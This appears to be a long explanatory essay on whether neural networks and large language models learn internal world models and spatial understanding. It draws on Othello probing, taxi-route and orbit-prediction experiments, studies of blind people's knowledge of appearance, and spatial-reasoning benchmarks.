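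Over 1,000 test positions, the edited network averaged 0.12 errors per position, counting both illegal moves it predicted and legal moves it missed. Its predictions before the edit averaged 2.68 errors by the same standard. The researchers also tried 1,000 boards that no legal game can reach, and the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The network can't have memorised the right moves for those boards, because no game in its training data led to one.

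### What a probe can and cannot show

A successful probe shows that the activations contain some information, but the network may not be using it. The intervention addresses this problem. Another problem is that the probe may be computing the board itself. The moves determine the board, so a powerful enough probe could recover the moves from the activations and play the game through, even if the network had never tracked the board. The comparison with an untrained network helps test for this.

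A failed probe is even weaker evidence, because it may have looked for the wrong categories. Li and colleagues needed a two-layer probe because a linear probe, which only takes weighted sums of the activations, always got more than 20% of squares wrong. They concluded that the network's representation of the board was essentially nonlinear. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the network classified discs as "mine" or "yours", relative to the player whose turn it was, rather than as black or white. The rules are the same for both players. With the new labels, a linear probe read up to 99.6% of squares correctly, compared with 75% for black and white.

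A linear probe has little capacity to work out the board by itself, so this result makes it more likely that the network had already worked it out. It also made editing much simpler. Nanda and colleagues could flip a disc by adding a single vector to the activations at each layer, with an average of 0.10 errors per position, and could erase a disc with an average of 0.02.

But the internal board doesn't explain everything the network does. From about the middle of a game, the network sometimes found the legal moves before the layer where the probe could first read the whole board correctly, and this became more common toward the end. As the game board fills up, each remaining empty square becomes more likely to be a legal move, so the network may have a shortcut that needs less information. Edits to the internal board still changed its predictions late in the game, which suggests that it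 uses both methods.

### A taxi driver with an impossible map

In the Othello experiment, the network that predicted moves well also had an internal representation of the board. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, found that a network can predict well without a coherent internal map. They took the starting points and destinations of real New York taxi rides and computed routes between them on a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 stretches of street. Each training sequence gave the start, the destination and a list of directions such as "north" or "east". One network learned from shortest routes, another from routes that were shortest under varying traffic, and a third from random wandering through the streets.

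The networks produced valid routes 96% to 99% of the time for pairs of places not in the training data. The network trained on shortest routes found the shortest one 97% of the time. A probe could also read the taxi's current intersection from the activations with at least 91% accuracy. By the tests earlier researchers had used, the networks seemed to have learned Manhattan's street map.

Vafa and colleagues argue that a high rate of legal next moves can be very poor evidence that a model tracks the board. Suppose two players drop discs into a grid with seven columns and 1,000 rows, and stop only when the grid is full. A program that picks columns at random keeps no record of the discs, yet its move is legal in more than 99% of positions because columns are rarely full. Differences between two positions may affect which moves are legal only many moves later.

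The researchers therefore tested longer continuations. If two taxis reach the same corner by different streets and have the same destination, they can take exactly the same onward routes, so a network with a coherent map should accept the same continuations for both. The test is demanding, since a single disagreement among 30 sampled continuations is enough to fail. To test the practical consequences, the researchers separately replaced some of the network's turns at random with other legal turns, as roadworks might force a driver to do, while making sure the destination could still be reached.

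| Training routes | Same continuations from the same place | Valid routes, no detours | 1% of turns replaced | 10% replaced | 50% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 10% | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest in varying traffic | 5% | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Random wandering | 50% | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% |

The sequences of shortest routes averaged about 40 tokens, so with a 1% chance of a detour at each token, about 67% of routes (0.99^40) should have no detours. The network completed 69%, so a single detour seems to have usually been enough to make it fail.

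The researchers also tried to draw a map from the networks' directions. Their program used real streets where possible and invented one only when a route required it. Even for the network that had learned from random wandering, the map contained streets labelled north-west that ran east, and others that could exist only as flyovers. Isolated mistakes don't explain this, because when the researchers added random mistakes to correct routes at the same rate as the network's errors, the resulting map was much closer to Manhattan.

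Vafa and colleagues then applied their tests to the two original Othello networks. The network trained on random games recognised 98% of cases where different openings led to the same board, and it still played almost perfectly when the researchers replaced some of its moves. The championship network recognised almost none of these cases, and it finished only 5% of games legally when they replaced a tenth of its moves. The two networks have the same design, so the difference must come from their training data.

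One explanation is that the random data is more varied. A network trained only on sensible routes or clever moves can rely on patterns in them, while random play keeps producing situations in which those patterns fail. The random datasets were also much larger, which could explain the difference instead. But the network trained on routes in varying traffic did no better after detours than the one trained on plain shortest routes, despite having more than ten times as many routes to learn from, so variety is the more likely explanation, at least for the taxi routes.

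### Predicting orbits without gravity

In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses, which let him predict the planets' positions accurately. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravitation that also applied to many other problems. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that predicts orbits would also learn Newton's law.

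They simulated ten million sequences of planetary positions, each from a different solar system, and trained a network to predict what came next. Its predictions were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 means no error. They then gave it a little further training on a new task, which was to state the gravitational force on a planet. By Newton's law this force depends on the two masses and the distance between them:

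F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

A network that already represented masses and distances should need only a few examples to learn to predict the force. The researchers showed the network the correct force at 1% of the points on the orbits in our solar system, and it predicted the force poorly at the rest. A simple program that had the true masses, positions and velocities did well with the same amount of data.

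In a larger test on thousands of simulated systems, researchers used software that searches for a formula to fit the network's answers. It produced a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. When the software fitted the answers of a program with access to the true quantities, it found Newton's law every time.

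A planet is so much lighter than its star that its mass barely affects its orbit, so positions alone would not reveal it. The researchers allowed for this by including two correct force values from each test system in the further training, which left only the distance to vary. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, and it still failed to recover the law.

The experiment shows that the network did not learn Newton's mechanics in a form it could reuse. But the network did predict orbits in solar systems it had never encountered, so it may still have learned something general. Kepler, who could predict orbits but did not know Newton's mechanics, would have failed the same test. Vafa and colleagues acknowledge that their method can only check for a world model the tester specified in advance, so it could miss a different but useful one.

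The result also does not show that neural networks in general cannot find the law. Vafa and colleagues cite an earlier network that recovered it from orbital data, after its designers had built Newton's laws of motion into it. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) examines why the ordinary network failed, which it describes as still unclear.

### World model or rules of thumb

Researchers interpret these results in two ways. One is that a network that predicts sequences well enough comes to represent the situation behind them, updates that representation with each move, and uses it to predict what can come next. The other is that the network learns many local rules, each of which works for part of the training data, and never represents the situation as a whole.

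Benjamin Spiegel, a doctoral student at Brown University, defends the second view in The Gradient's *AGI Is Not Multimodal* (2025). His definition of AGI includes physical problems such as repairing a car or untying a knot, and he argues that manipulating symbols won't solve them. He says that training a network to predict the next token preserves only the information that helps with that prediction. If the network can predict well using something easier to learn than a world model, it will probably learn that instead.

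Spiegel's example from language is "The fridge is in the apple". The sentence is grammatical, but people reject it because they know fridges are bigger than apples. A system that knew nothing about size could also reject it if it had a special grammatical rule that let "the apple" be in "the fridge" but not the reverse. It would need an enormous number of such rules, but Spiegel thinks a large enough body of text could supply them. He conjectures that language models work roughly like this, by memorising very abstract rules about symbols.

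He also cites a rule that other researchers found in the Othello network: if B4 does not appear before A4 in the list of moves, then B4 is empty. This is often true, but it fails in any game where B4 is played after A4. A program that kept track of the board wouldn't need such a rule.

Rules of this kind cannot easily explain the intervention experiment on their own. When the researchers turned a white disc black by editing the network's activations, the list of moves stayed the same, so a rule that goes straight from the list to the next move would have given the same answer as before. Instead, the predictions followed the edited board, even when that board was impossible. The network may well use crude rules to work out which squares are full, but it then uses the resulting board to choose moves, so the two readings are compatible here.

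The taxi routes and the championship games fit Spiegel's view better, as does an Othello result in the orbit paper. Networks of another design, called Mamba, were trained on Othello games and then taught to report the whole board. They often got squares wrong, but the board they reported frequently allowed the same legal moves as the real one. The networks seem to have kept about as much information about the board as they needed for the next move.

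Spiegel's principle can even explain the success with random games. Random players have no strategy to imitate, and telling which moves are legal usually requires knowing the colours on the board, so a model has few easier patterns to learn instead. If this is right, training a model to predict the next token does sometimes produce a world model, when the data leaves no easier way to predict. How often this is true of ordinary text is unknown.

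His other argument is that text often lacks the information a task requires. No result with Othello can answer it, because a list of moves determines the whole board. A written description of a kitchen, by contrast, leaves out most of what someone needs to know to wash the dishes in it. But missing information can't explain the taxi results, since a few million routes are more than enough to work out a map of Manhattan. The argument is also weaker for tasks that consist of records and rules, which are closer to Othello than to washing dishes.

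### Rooms described in words

Large language models learn about space from descriptions rather than from lists of moves. Pan, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Build World Models From Text?*, tested thirteen of them on 100 simulated houses, using text alone. (A later section covers tests that use images.) They described each house in eight languages, including English, Mandarin, Arabic and Thai, and also in a structured format without ordinary sentences. Each model faced more than 47,000 scored items at six levels:

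- Level 0: recall a fact about a single object
- Level 1: relate an object to something near it
- Level 2: combine facts about several objects
- Level 3: convert between directions in the house and directions from a viewer's position, or work out what changes when the viewer turns
- Level 4: update the scene after one or more actions
- Level 5: write out the objects in the house and how they are arranged

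Scores fell sharply at level 3. In English, DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered about 89% of level 0 items correctly but only about a quarter of level 3 items. Every model that could do the basic recall scored less than half as well on viewpoints, in every language. The table gives some models' averages over the eight languages, with partial credit at level 5.

| | Viewpoint (level 3) | Updating (level 4) | Writing out the layout (level 5) |
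|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 29% | 40% | 74% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 21% | 43% | 63% |
| Qwen3.5-Flash | 12% | 44% | 70% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 22% | 61% | 84% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16% | 31% | 56% |
| People (small pilot) | 0% | 41% | not tested |

The models were also better at listing the objects in a house than at identifying what each one was in or on. When Llama-3.1-8B wrote out a layout in English, it scored 87% for objects and 53% for the relations between them.

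The human scores in the bottom row weaken the support these results seem to give the critics. Pan and colleagues gave a sample of the items to at least three native speakers of each language, who read the same text and could not take notes. These speakers scored zero on viewpoints in all eight languages. A test on which fluent adults score zero can't show that models lack a spatial ability that people have. The pilot also doesn't show that people are worse at this than GPT-4o, because it was very small and counted skipped items as wrong. People can usually work out these viewpoints if they can sketch the room or walk around it.

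Pan and colleagues think that people and models both fail because text puts too much strain on working memory. This is doubtful for the models, because they can refer back to the full description while they answer. If the difficulty lies in doing everything at once, writing out intermediate steps should help. Doing so raised DeepSeek's score on English viewpoint items from 10% to 43%, but lowered Qwen2.5-7B's by 16 points. The researchers predict that a notepad would help both people and models, but they have not yet tested this.

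GPT-4o scored 52% on updating in English, 30% in Arabic and 62% in the structured format, though the houses were the same. Any representation it builds therefore depends heavily on the wording. Part of the gap between English and Arabic may come from weaker reading of Arabic rather than weaker reasoning about space, since Arabic scores were low on simple recall too.

Pan and colleagues did not test the strongest models available in 2026. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and they left out models trained to reason at length. Their results are therefore weak evidence about the latest systems.

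### From small networks to large ones

The Othello and taxi networks each learned one tiny world, from data that covered it far more thoroughly than internet text covers kitchens or staircases. These networks show what next-token training can produce and how it can fail, but not how often either happens in a large model.

Some of the findings hold for larger networks. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and report that all seven learned the layout of the board, with up to 99% accuracy. But the models learned it from Othello games, so it is still unclear whether they would learn the layout of anything from general text. Vafa and colleagues cite more direct evidence, a study in which larger language models connected compass directions with positions on a grid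 and could handle new layouts.

The same inconsistency appears in large language models. Vafa and colleagues gave eight of them puzzles about three people in three seats, with clues such as "Person A is sitting in seat 1". GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues fixed the whole arrangement. The researchers then gave it pairs of different clue lists that allowed exactly the same arrangements, and asked whether a further statement was possible. It treated the two lists consistently in only 21% of cases. But GPT-4 came out in 2023, and the study predates models trained to reason at length, which may do better.

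A current large model can also write out the board after every move, or send the start and destination to a mapping program that stores the actual streets. The small networks could do neither, and the taxi network had to give each turn immediately. An incoherent internal map then does much less harm, as long as the model uses the program when it needs to.

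## Blind people and text-only models: what language teaches about the visible world

LeCun's estimate of the data a child takes in by age four counts only what passes through the optic nerve. A child born blind receives almost none of that data and still grows up generally intelligent, so sight can't be what language models are missing. But blind children also learn by touching, hearing, moving around and talking to people, while a text-only model has only text. Studies of blind people can show whether sight is necessary for knowing about visible things, but only tests of the models can show whether language is enough by itself.

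### Which animals look alike

The philosopher John Locke thought that no amount of explanation could make a blind person understand colour. He argued that someone who learned that marigolds are yellow might repeat the fact correctly while believing that "yellow" was a texture. In *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) examined what blind people learn about appearance. They recruited 20 adults blind from birth, 20 sighted adults of similar age and education, and another 35 sighted people online.

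The participants worked with animals' names, in Braille or in print. They ranked 13 animals by size and 15 by height. They also sorted 30 animals into piles three times, by shape, by skin texture and by colour. For each pair of animals, the researchers counted how many people in each group had put both in the same pile, then compared the groups. In the first three columns below, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relation. The last column shows how briefly and consistently sighted people described their piles, with higher numbers for features that are easier to put into words.

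| | Blind group and sighted group | Average blind person and sighted group | Average sighted person and sighted group | Ease of description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.81 | 0.46 | 0.60 | 0.11 |
| Skin texture | 0.77 | 0.44 | 0.74 | 0.17 |
| Colour | 0.35 | 0.12 | 0.53 | 0.47 |

Blind people did best on shape, which sighted people struggled to describe, and worst on colour, which takes only a word or two to describe. If they learned about appearance mainly by remembering what sighted people told them, they should have done best on colour.

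Kim and colleagues conclude that blind people mostly infer what an animal looks like from what kind of animal it is. Someone who knows that a robin is a bird can work out that it has feathers and wings. Colour is hard to infer this way, because polar bears, swans and sheep are all white but have little else in common.

The blind participants' mistakes support this explanation. Asked which of a parrot, an ostrich and a giraffe had the most different shape, 65% of sighted people chose the parrot, while 63% of blind people chose the giraffe, the only one that isn't a bird. Half of the blind participants thought hippos have fur, as most land mammals do. Blind participants were also more likely to say, correctly, that sharks have scales, as fish do. Most sighted people said skin, since shark scales are too fine to see easily.

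One objection is that a colour can be easy to describe but rarely mentioned. People seldom say that a polar bear is white, because everyone they talk to already knows. Kim and colleagues considered this possibility but knew of no evidence for it. Ostarek, Van Paridon and Montero-Melis (2019) drew on large collections of text to argue the claim in the title of their reply, *Sighted people's language is not helpful for blind individuals' acquisition of typical animal colors*.

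Results from language models suggest that text contains the colours of familiar things but seldom states them. *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories* (Hauptman, Keil and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which smaller models labelled bananas green, apparently because writers mention a banana's colour more often when it is unusual. GPT-4, a much larger model, correctly gives brown for aardvarks and pink for axolotls. In an earlier experiment, only half of the blind participants called bananas yellow and polar bears white. LeCun may therefore be right that people rarely write down what everyone knows, but a model can still learn colours from those rare mentions by training on trillions of words, far more than any human could read.

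### Hands, ears and conversation

The results with blind people don't carry over directly to text-only models. A blind person who hears that something is round has held round things. Locke thought a blind person could learn the shape of an unfamiliar statue from a description, though not its colour, because touch had already taught them about shape. Kim and colleagues cannot fully rule out touch as the reason their participants did better on shape. A text-only model has never held anything, so it has to learn "round" from language alone, as a blind person has to learn "yellow".

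Touch does seem to affect how blind people represent concepts. In *Gestural and Verbal Evidence*, which compared blind and sighted people's concepts, participants conveyed words by silent gesture. Blind people gestured relatively less often than sighted people for animals and for objects too large or distant to handle, but just as often for objects they could pick up. Blind people can also ask what a word means, be corrected when they misuse it, and learn how big a room is by walking across it.

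Blind people can disagree with sighted people without being ignorant. *Neural specialization for ‘visual’ concepts emerges in the absence of vision* reports that blind and sighted people differ more in how they compare birds, such as a crow and a dove, than in how they compare places, such as a swamp and a bay. Sighted city dwellers tend to judge animals by their looks, while experts rely more on behaviour and ecology, so a blind person who groups birds differently may be using better criteria.

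Hauptman and colleagues asked 19 adults blind from birth, 59 sighted adults and a text-only version of GPT-4 to guess how many colours 60 objects have. The objects came in pairs of similar shape, such as a fairy tale book and an instruction manual. In each pair, having many colours helps only one of the objects do its job. All three groups guessed more colours for objects like the fairy tale book, by about the same margin.

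Individual blind people's answers had an average correlation of 0.59 with those of the sighted reference group, compared with 0.72 for sighted individuals. GPT-4's answers had an average correlation of 0.50 with both blind and sighted individuals, so the model had some success at predicting sighted people's answers, but clearly less than the blind participants did. It also made at least one error that no person made. Its estimate for scrapbooking tape was nearly five standard deviations above its own average, while sighted people put the tape slightly below theirs.

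The explanations differed too. A blind participant said that fairy tale books are for children and that colours catch a child's attention. This kind of reasoning could work even for an object nobody has ever described. GPT-4 justified its answer about instruction manuals with the phrase "Most I've seen", as a sighted person would. It may have reasoned as the blind participant did and then produced a sighted person's explanation, or it may have relied on a huge store of descriptions. Hauptman and colleagues leave this open.

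### Rating the smell of a flower

Colour is only one part of what people know about an object. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features of human concepts*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) compared human and model ratings of about 4,442 words on 18 features. The human ratings came from two earlier surveys with more than 4,000 participants in total. Seven features, such as how pleasant or exciting a word is, do not refer directly to the senses. Six concern sight, touch, hearing, smell, taste and internal sensation. The other five concern parts of the body used in action. A rater might judge how much people experience "flower" by smelling it, or through actions of the torso.

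The researchers gave four models the same instructions as the people. For each feature, they checked whether a model agreed with an individual person about as well as one person agrees with another. The table shows how many features passed this test.

| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM | GPT-4 | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data, according to Xu and colleagues | Text | Text | Text and images | Text and images |
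| Features without direct reference to the senses (of 7) | 4 | 2 | 7 | 3 |
| Sensory features (of 6) | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Motor features (of 5) | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Agreement was lower for sensory features than for the first group, and generally lowest for motor features. The pattern hardly changed when the researchers controlled for how concrete each word was, so trouble with concrete words doesn't explain it. They suggest that people may write less about the movements involved in using things than about how things look, or that knowledge of movement may depend more on having a body.

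The seven features in the first group include size, meaning how large a thing or idea is. GPT-3.5 matched the level of human agreement on size but not on sight. Knowing that a whale is larger than a bucket is spatial knowledge, and the model seems to have learned it from text.

These ratings measure something narrower than understanding. A person who rates how much they experience "flower" by smell is reporting their own experience, while a model that has never smelled anything can only predict what people would say. A blind person who answered honestly would give low ratings for sight and so disagree with the sighted average, without misunderstanding the word. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* used such ratings to look for these differences and to test whether touch makes up for missing sight. A low score therefore shows that a model predicts human reports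 badly, but not that it would fail at a task involving flowers.

### What changed with images

GPT-4 did much better than GPT-3.5 on the features most closely related to sight. In an earlier version of the study, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023), the correlation with human ratings rose from 0.27 to 0.76 for sight, and from 0.26 to 0.91 for how easy a thing is to imagine. It rose less, from 0.38 to 0.58, for actions of the foot or leg.

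In the 2025 version, Xu and colleagues used human ratings to measure how closely each of the 18 features is related to sight. This measure explained about 70% of the variation in how much GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5, as one would expect if images were responsible for the improvement. The benefit seems to have extended to touch, perhaps because a photograph of velvet gives some information about how it feels.

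The evidence from Google's models is weaker. The same calculation explained only 26% of the variation in Gemini's improvement over PaLM, and Gemini didn't reach human agreement on any sensory feature. GPT-4 also differed from GPT-3.5 in ways other than its training on images, and OpenAI has published little about how it trained either model. Xu and colleagues can therefore show only that the improvement fits the pattern that training on images would produce.

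A later experiment makes the role of images harder to interpret, since a model that can take in images evidently won't always answer well about visual experience. *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?* (Wu, Conde and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o-mini, a small model that accepts images. The correlation between its ratings and people's was −0.08 for sight, lower than GPT-3.5's in the earlier study, though the two studies used different sets of words.

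Wu and colleagues then trained the model further on human ratings of 2,358 English words. The correlation between its ratings and people's rose above 0.8 on seven of eleven sensory and motor features. Training on Dutch ratings also improved its answers about English words. The Dutch ratings covered only the senses, but the model also improved on the motor features.

A few thousand ratings can't have taught the model how every other word relates to the senses, so it must already have had much of the relevant information. The extra training taught it to use that information on a rating scale. If so, poor ratings understate the information models have. But the improvement depended largely on the format of the training. When the researchers trained the model on similar material written as questions and answers, its ratings barely improved, and on five of the eleven features they were no better.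 Information that a model can use in one format but not in another is less useful than the same knowledge in a person.

### Learning to see from text

Text can also prepare a model to learn from pictures later. Han, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Learning to See Before Seeing*, with more than 100 controlled experiments at Meta and Oxford. They trained language models of several sizes on text alone, then connected each one to a vision encoder and gave it a fairly small amount of training with images. If two models receive the same images but different text, any difference in how well they handle pictures must come from the text.

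In one set of experiments, researchers trained 16 identical models, each on 30 billion tokens from a single kind of source, such as law, biology, food or computer code. The models that did best on questions about counting, depth and the arrangement of objects had learned either from text full of reasoning, such as code, mathematics and academic papers, or from text that describes the visible world, such as writing about art and food.

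A little visual description was essential, but adding more soon stopped helping, while adding more reasoning text kept improving the models' ability to reason about pictures. Recognising what is in a picture depended more on the vision encoder and the training with images. So a model can apparently learn from mathematics or code how to combine facts about a scene, but it still needs images to learn what the scene contains.

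Despite the paper's title, the models had learned from images before they were tested. The vision encoder was already trained on images, and the language models then trained on about a million captioned pictures and two million further examples with images. The best scores on the spatial questions were only a little above 42%. Some of the benefit may come from better guessing, since Han and colleagues show that models can answer some visual questions from the wording alone. Their experiments still establish that text makes later visual learning much easier.

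They also cite cleaner evidence of what models learn about appearance before any training with images. Language models can write programs that draw objects and scenes. Other researchers used pictures made this way to train ordinary vision systems, which then worked on real photographs. A model that had learned only which words go together, and nothing about the shapes they refer to, could hardly have produced such pictures.

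Han and colleagues connect this to the "Platonic representation hypothesis", the idea that text and images are both partial records of the same world, so large models trained on either come to represent it in similar ways. The hypothesis could hold for what both text and images record, but not for what one of them leaves out.

### Space without pictures

The blindness studies suggest that "visual and spatial understanding" is at least two abilities, though people who say language models lack it usually treat it as one. Only the eyes detect visual properties such as colour and glare. People can learn about spatial properties, such as position, distance, size and shape, by touching and moving as well as by looking.

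In *The Missing Root*, Magnan and Kozlowski (2026) base a new design on this distinction. They point out that people with congenital aphantasia, who can't form mental pictures at will, do as well as anyone else at rotating objects mentally and remembering layouts. People born blind also develop an accurate sense of space. Magnan and Kozlowski infer that a language model needs a way to hold shapes and positions, but not necessarily as images.

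The system combines a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, with a second, narrower network that adds 4.4% to the model's size. A separate memory, called the workspace, stores the objects in a two-dimensional scene. Each object has five numbers for its position, rotation and size, and 32 more for its shape. The shape numbers come from 128 points around the object's outline, so the system never uses a picture.

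Suppose the instructions put a triangle at −0.6 on a horizontal line and a cup at 0.2, then move the triangle 0.8 to the right and ask whether it is inside the cup. The system works roughly like this:

1. The model creates an empty entry in the workspace for each object.
2. It fills in the position, size and shape of each one.
3. It changes the triangle's position when it reads the instruction to move it.
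4. It loses access to all the earlier text and answers the question from the workspace alone.

Without the last step, the model could add 0.8 to −0.6 and ignore the workspace. Blocking the text also lets the researchers test whether the model uses the workspace, by replacing its contents with zeros or random numbers and checking whether the answers go wrong. They report that the model depends on it.

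Magnan and Kozlowski taught the system shapes by matching 2,840 nouns to about 50 basic outlines, such as discs, rods and crescents. It then produced suitable shapes for nouns they had left out, including "umbrella" and "croissant", mainly by blending the outlines of the nouns it treated as most similar to the new one. The language model must therefore already have had some information about which things share a shape, presumably from text.

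But the researchers supplied the geometry as coordinates and outlines, along with a memory to keep them in. Their experiment shows that a language model can use a spatial workspace without images, but not that it would gain one from text alone. The scene was also flat and held only a few rigid objects, which makes it far simpler than a kitchen. The design suggests a remedy for the viewpoint problems that Pan and colleagues set, since a workspace can help a model in some of the ways a sketch helps a person.

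If this approach works on a larger scale, the critics' argument about space shows only that a language model is missing a component, not that it can't be one part of a general system.

### Text-only models as a natural experiment

Researchers can't ethically raise a child on text alone, but developers have trained many models that way. Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025), in *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, see language models as a powerful tool for separating what different kinds of experience contribute to concepts. *Symbols and grounding in large language models* describes one way to do this, which is to give a text-only system and a grounded one the same tasks, with text as the only input and output, and look for differences. If there are none, grounding doesn't matter for those tasks.

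The first difficulty is knowing which models were trained only on text. Hauptman and colleagues describe their version of GPT-4 as trained exclusively on text, but Xu and colleagues, citing the available information, put GPT-4 among the models trained on text and images. A model that accepts only text may still have been trained on images. If Xu and colleagues are right, GPT-4's answers about colourful objects are weaker evidence of what language alone can teach.

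Even when the training data are known, two models from different developers will differ in size, the amount and quality of their text, and how much reinforcement learning they received. A text-only model may also have trained on text written by a multimodal one, and so have benefited indirectly from images. All text-only models also learn from mostly sighted authors, whose writing includes billions of descriptions of the visible world.

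Because of these problems, the lack of images is only one of several possible explanations when a text-only model does worse than a multimodal rival. If it does just as well, training on images was not necessary for that task, whatever else differs between the models. The exception is a text-only model that learned from a multimodal model's writing. GPT-3.5's ratings of pleasantness, excitement and size are a modest example of a text-only model doing as well, assuming it trained only on text.

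A better experiment on whether images improve reasoning about text would reverse the one by Han and colleagues. It would train two identical models on the same text, add images to the training of one, and test both on problems without pictures. A third model would need to receive extra text in place of the images, because otherwise the multimodal model might do better just because it trained for longer. If the multimodal model had an advantage on problems about furniture but not on problems about contracts, crediting the images would be reasonable.

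### Thinking without language

Critics also point to people who lack language rather than sight. As Musser noted, patients who have lost their language through brain damage can still reason, so thinking and language must be at least partly separate in the human brain. In *Language and Thought*, Rothschild (2024) lists Fedorenko and colleagues among the researchers who believe that language may contribute much less to thought than many people suppose. If they are right, it may seem odd to expect reasoning from a system trained on language.

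That doesn't follow. People can add without an abacus, but this doesn't show that an abacus can't add. The patients show that an adult brain can reason without using language in the moment, but they had spent years learning and using language before they lost it. How the human brain divides its work doesn't determine what a different kind of network can learn from text that records a great deal of human reasoning.

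Rothschild goes further and argues that language makes general reasoning feasible for machines. He compares file sizes, as LeCun does, but draws the opposite conclusion. Thirty seconds of very low-quality video takes up about 2.5 megabytes, and all of *War and Peace* about 3. The novel contains far more of what people care about because its author left out nearly everything else, and leaving it out makes prediction manageable.

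Rothschild's evidence is that only systems with extensive language training can reason across many subjects, such as people's goals, places and numbers. In a 2026 note added to his 2024 chapter, he says that later reasoning models support his conclusions. He denies that other networks fall short merely because their designers built them for narrow purposes. This is hard to verify, since no one has put comparable money and effort into a general system without language. LeCun's company is now attempting something close to that, and if it succeeds, the result would cast doubt on Rothschild's explanation.

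The brain-damage cases do support a more limited criticism. If language and reasoning can work separately in people, fluent writing is poor evidence that a model reasons well, so its reasoning needs to be tested separately.

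## Tests of space, time and physical action

Psychologists have long measured spatial ability separately from language, with puzzles about rotated shapes, hidden objects and imagined viewpoints. *Does Spatial Cognition Emerge in Frontier Models?* (2024) adapted fifteen such tasks for language models. Fourteen of them come in two versions, one with images and one that shows the layout in rows of characters. A model that fails with the images but succeeds with the characters can reason about the layout, so its difficulty is in interpreting the image.

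### The same puzzle in pictures and in characters

One perspective-taking task uses an image of scattered objects, such as a bat, a book and an apple. The model has to imagine standing next to the bat and facing the book, then choose the direction of the apple from four options. Guessing would score 25%, and people scored 80%. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4V scored between 22% and 28%. In the text version, people scored 75% and the same models scored between 50% and 68%.

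Another task tests memory for places. The model sees a board with five to eight blue blocks in random positions. At least four of the blocks light up one after another, each in a separate image. The model then sees the board with a number on every block and must pick the right sequence from four options. People made no mistakes with either images or text, while Claude scored 57% with images and 98% with text. The table lists three more tasks.

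| | Guessing | People, images | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, images | People, text | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined viewpoint | 25% | 80% | 22% | 75% | 50% |
| Order of lit blocks | 25% | 100% | 57% | 100% | 98% |
| Adding two grids of dots | 25% | 98% | 48% | 98% | 92% |
| Finding targets in a grid | 25% | 95% | 91% | 96% | 97% |
| Getting through a maze | 0% | no score | 2% | no score | 10% |

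Some of the study's other text versions are easier than the images they replace. The mental rotation task, for example, uses three-dimensional shapes in the images and flat ones in the text. But the advantage of text remains on the six tasks whose versions match closely, where Claude averaged 49% with images and 71% with text.

Claude usually failed the maze test even when the maze was given as text, so pictures weren't the only problem. It could see the whole maze from the start and had 250 moves to reach the goal. GPT-4o did better but solved only 22% of the mazes.

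Text also helped little when the models had to work out the layout of a larger space. The researchers led each model through a virtual environment, then asked it to point from one landmark to another. From first-person images, people chose the right direction 83% of the time and the three models 29% to 32%. With a text map that showed only the area around the current position, people's accuracy fell to 67% and the models' stayed at about 30%. When the models had to find a shortcut after a tour full of detours, the best score was 27% in text and 6% in first-person images, on a measure that gives full marks only for the shortest path. The taxi networks had a similar weakness, in that they could follow routes without having a coherent map.

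The researchers point out that no known animal combines such skill in higher reasoning with such poor spatial ability. They therefore warn against assuming that a model that wins a mathematics olympiad has a human winner's other abilities. The same caution applies to the critics. In people, a breakdown in spatial ability can be a sign of a wider disorder, but a model that gets lost in a maze need not have the other problems of a person who does.

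The models in this study date from 2023 and 2024. Later models do much better on comparable tests, but people are still well ahead on most of them.

### Puzzles for young children

*BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) contains 388 picture puzzles based on textbooks and developmental tests for children under 12. Most require the model to give its own answer, so guessing rarely works. In one puzzle, tangled lines connect a plastic cup, an old newspaper and an apple core to three coloured bins, and the model has to say which bin each item goes in. Gemini 3 Pro switched from one line to another at a crossing and sent the cup and the apple core to each other's bins.

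Sixteen adults with university degrees averaged 94.1% on the full set. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest score among the models at 49.7%, followed by GPT-5.2 at 34.4%, and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 14.2%. The adults made no mistakes when counting the visible and hidden blocks in a three-dimensional stack, while no model got more than 20.5% of those puzzles right.

Chen and colleagues also tested children aged 3, 6, 10 and 12, with 20 in each group. Most models scored well below the average three-year-old, and Gemini 3 Pro scored about 20 percentage points below the six-year-olds. These comparisons are much less reliable than the one with adults, because the children all came from one school and answered only 20 of the puzzles, so a 20-point gap is a difference of four puzzles.

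Chen and colleagues think the models fail because they turn shapes into words. When Gemini had to find the piece that fitted a gap, it described the candidates as having a "shoulder" or a narrow "neck", then chose one whose outline didn't fit. A person compares the outlines directly. Liu, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Spatial Reasoning in Multimodal Large Language Models*, trace the problem to the vision encoder, which developers train mainly to match images with language. A caption for the puzzle with the bins might be "three objects and some tangled lines". An encoder can learn to match that caption without keeping track of where each line goes.

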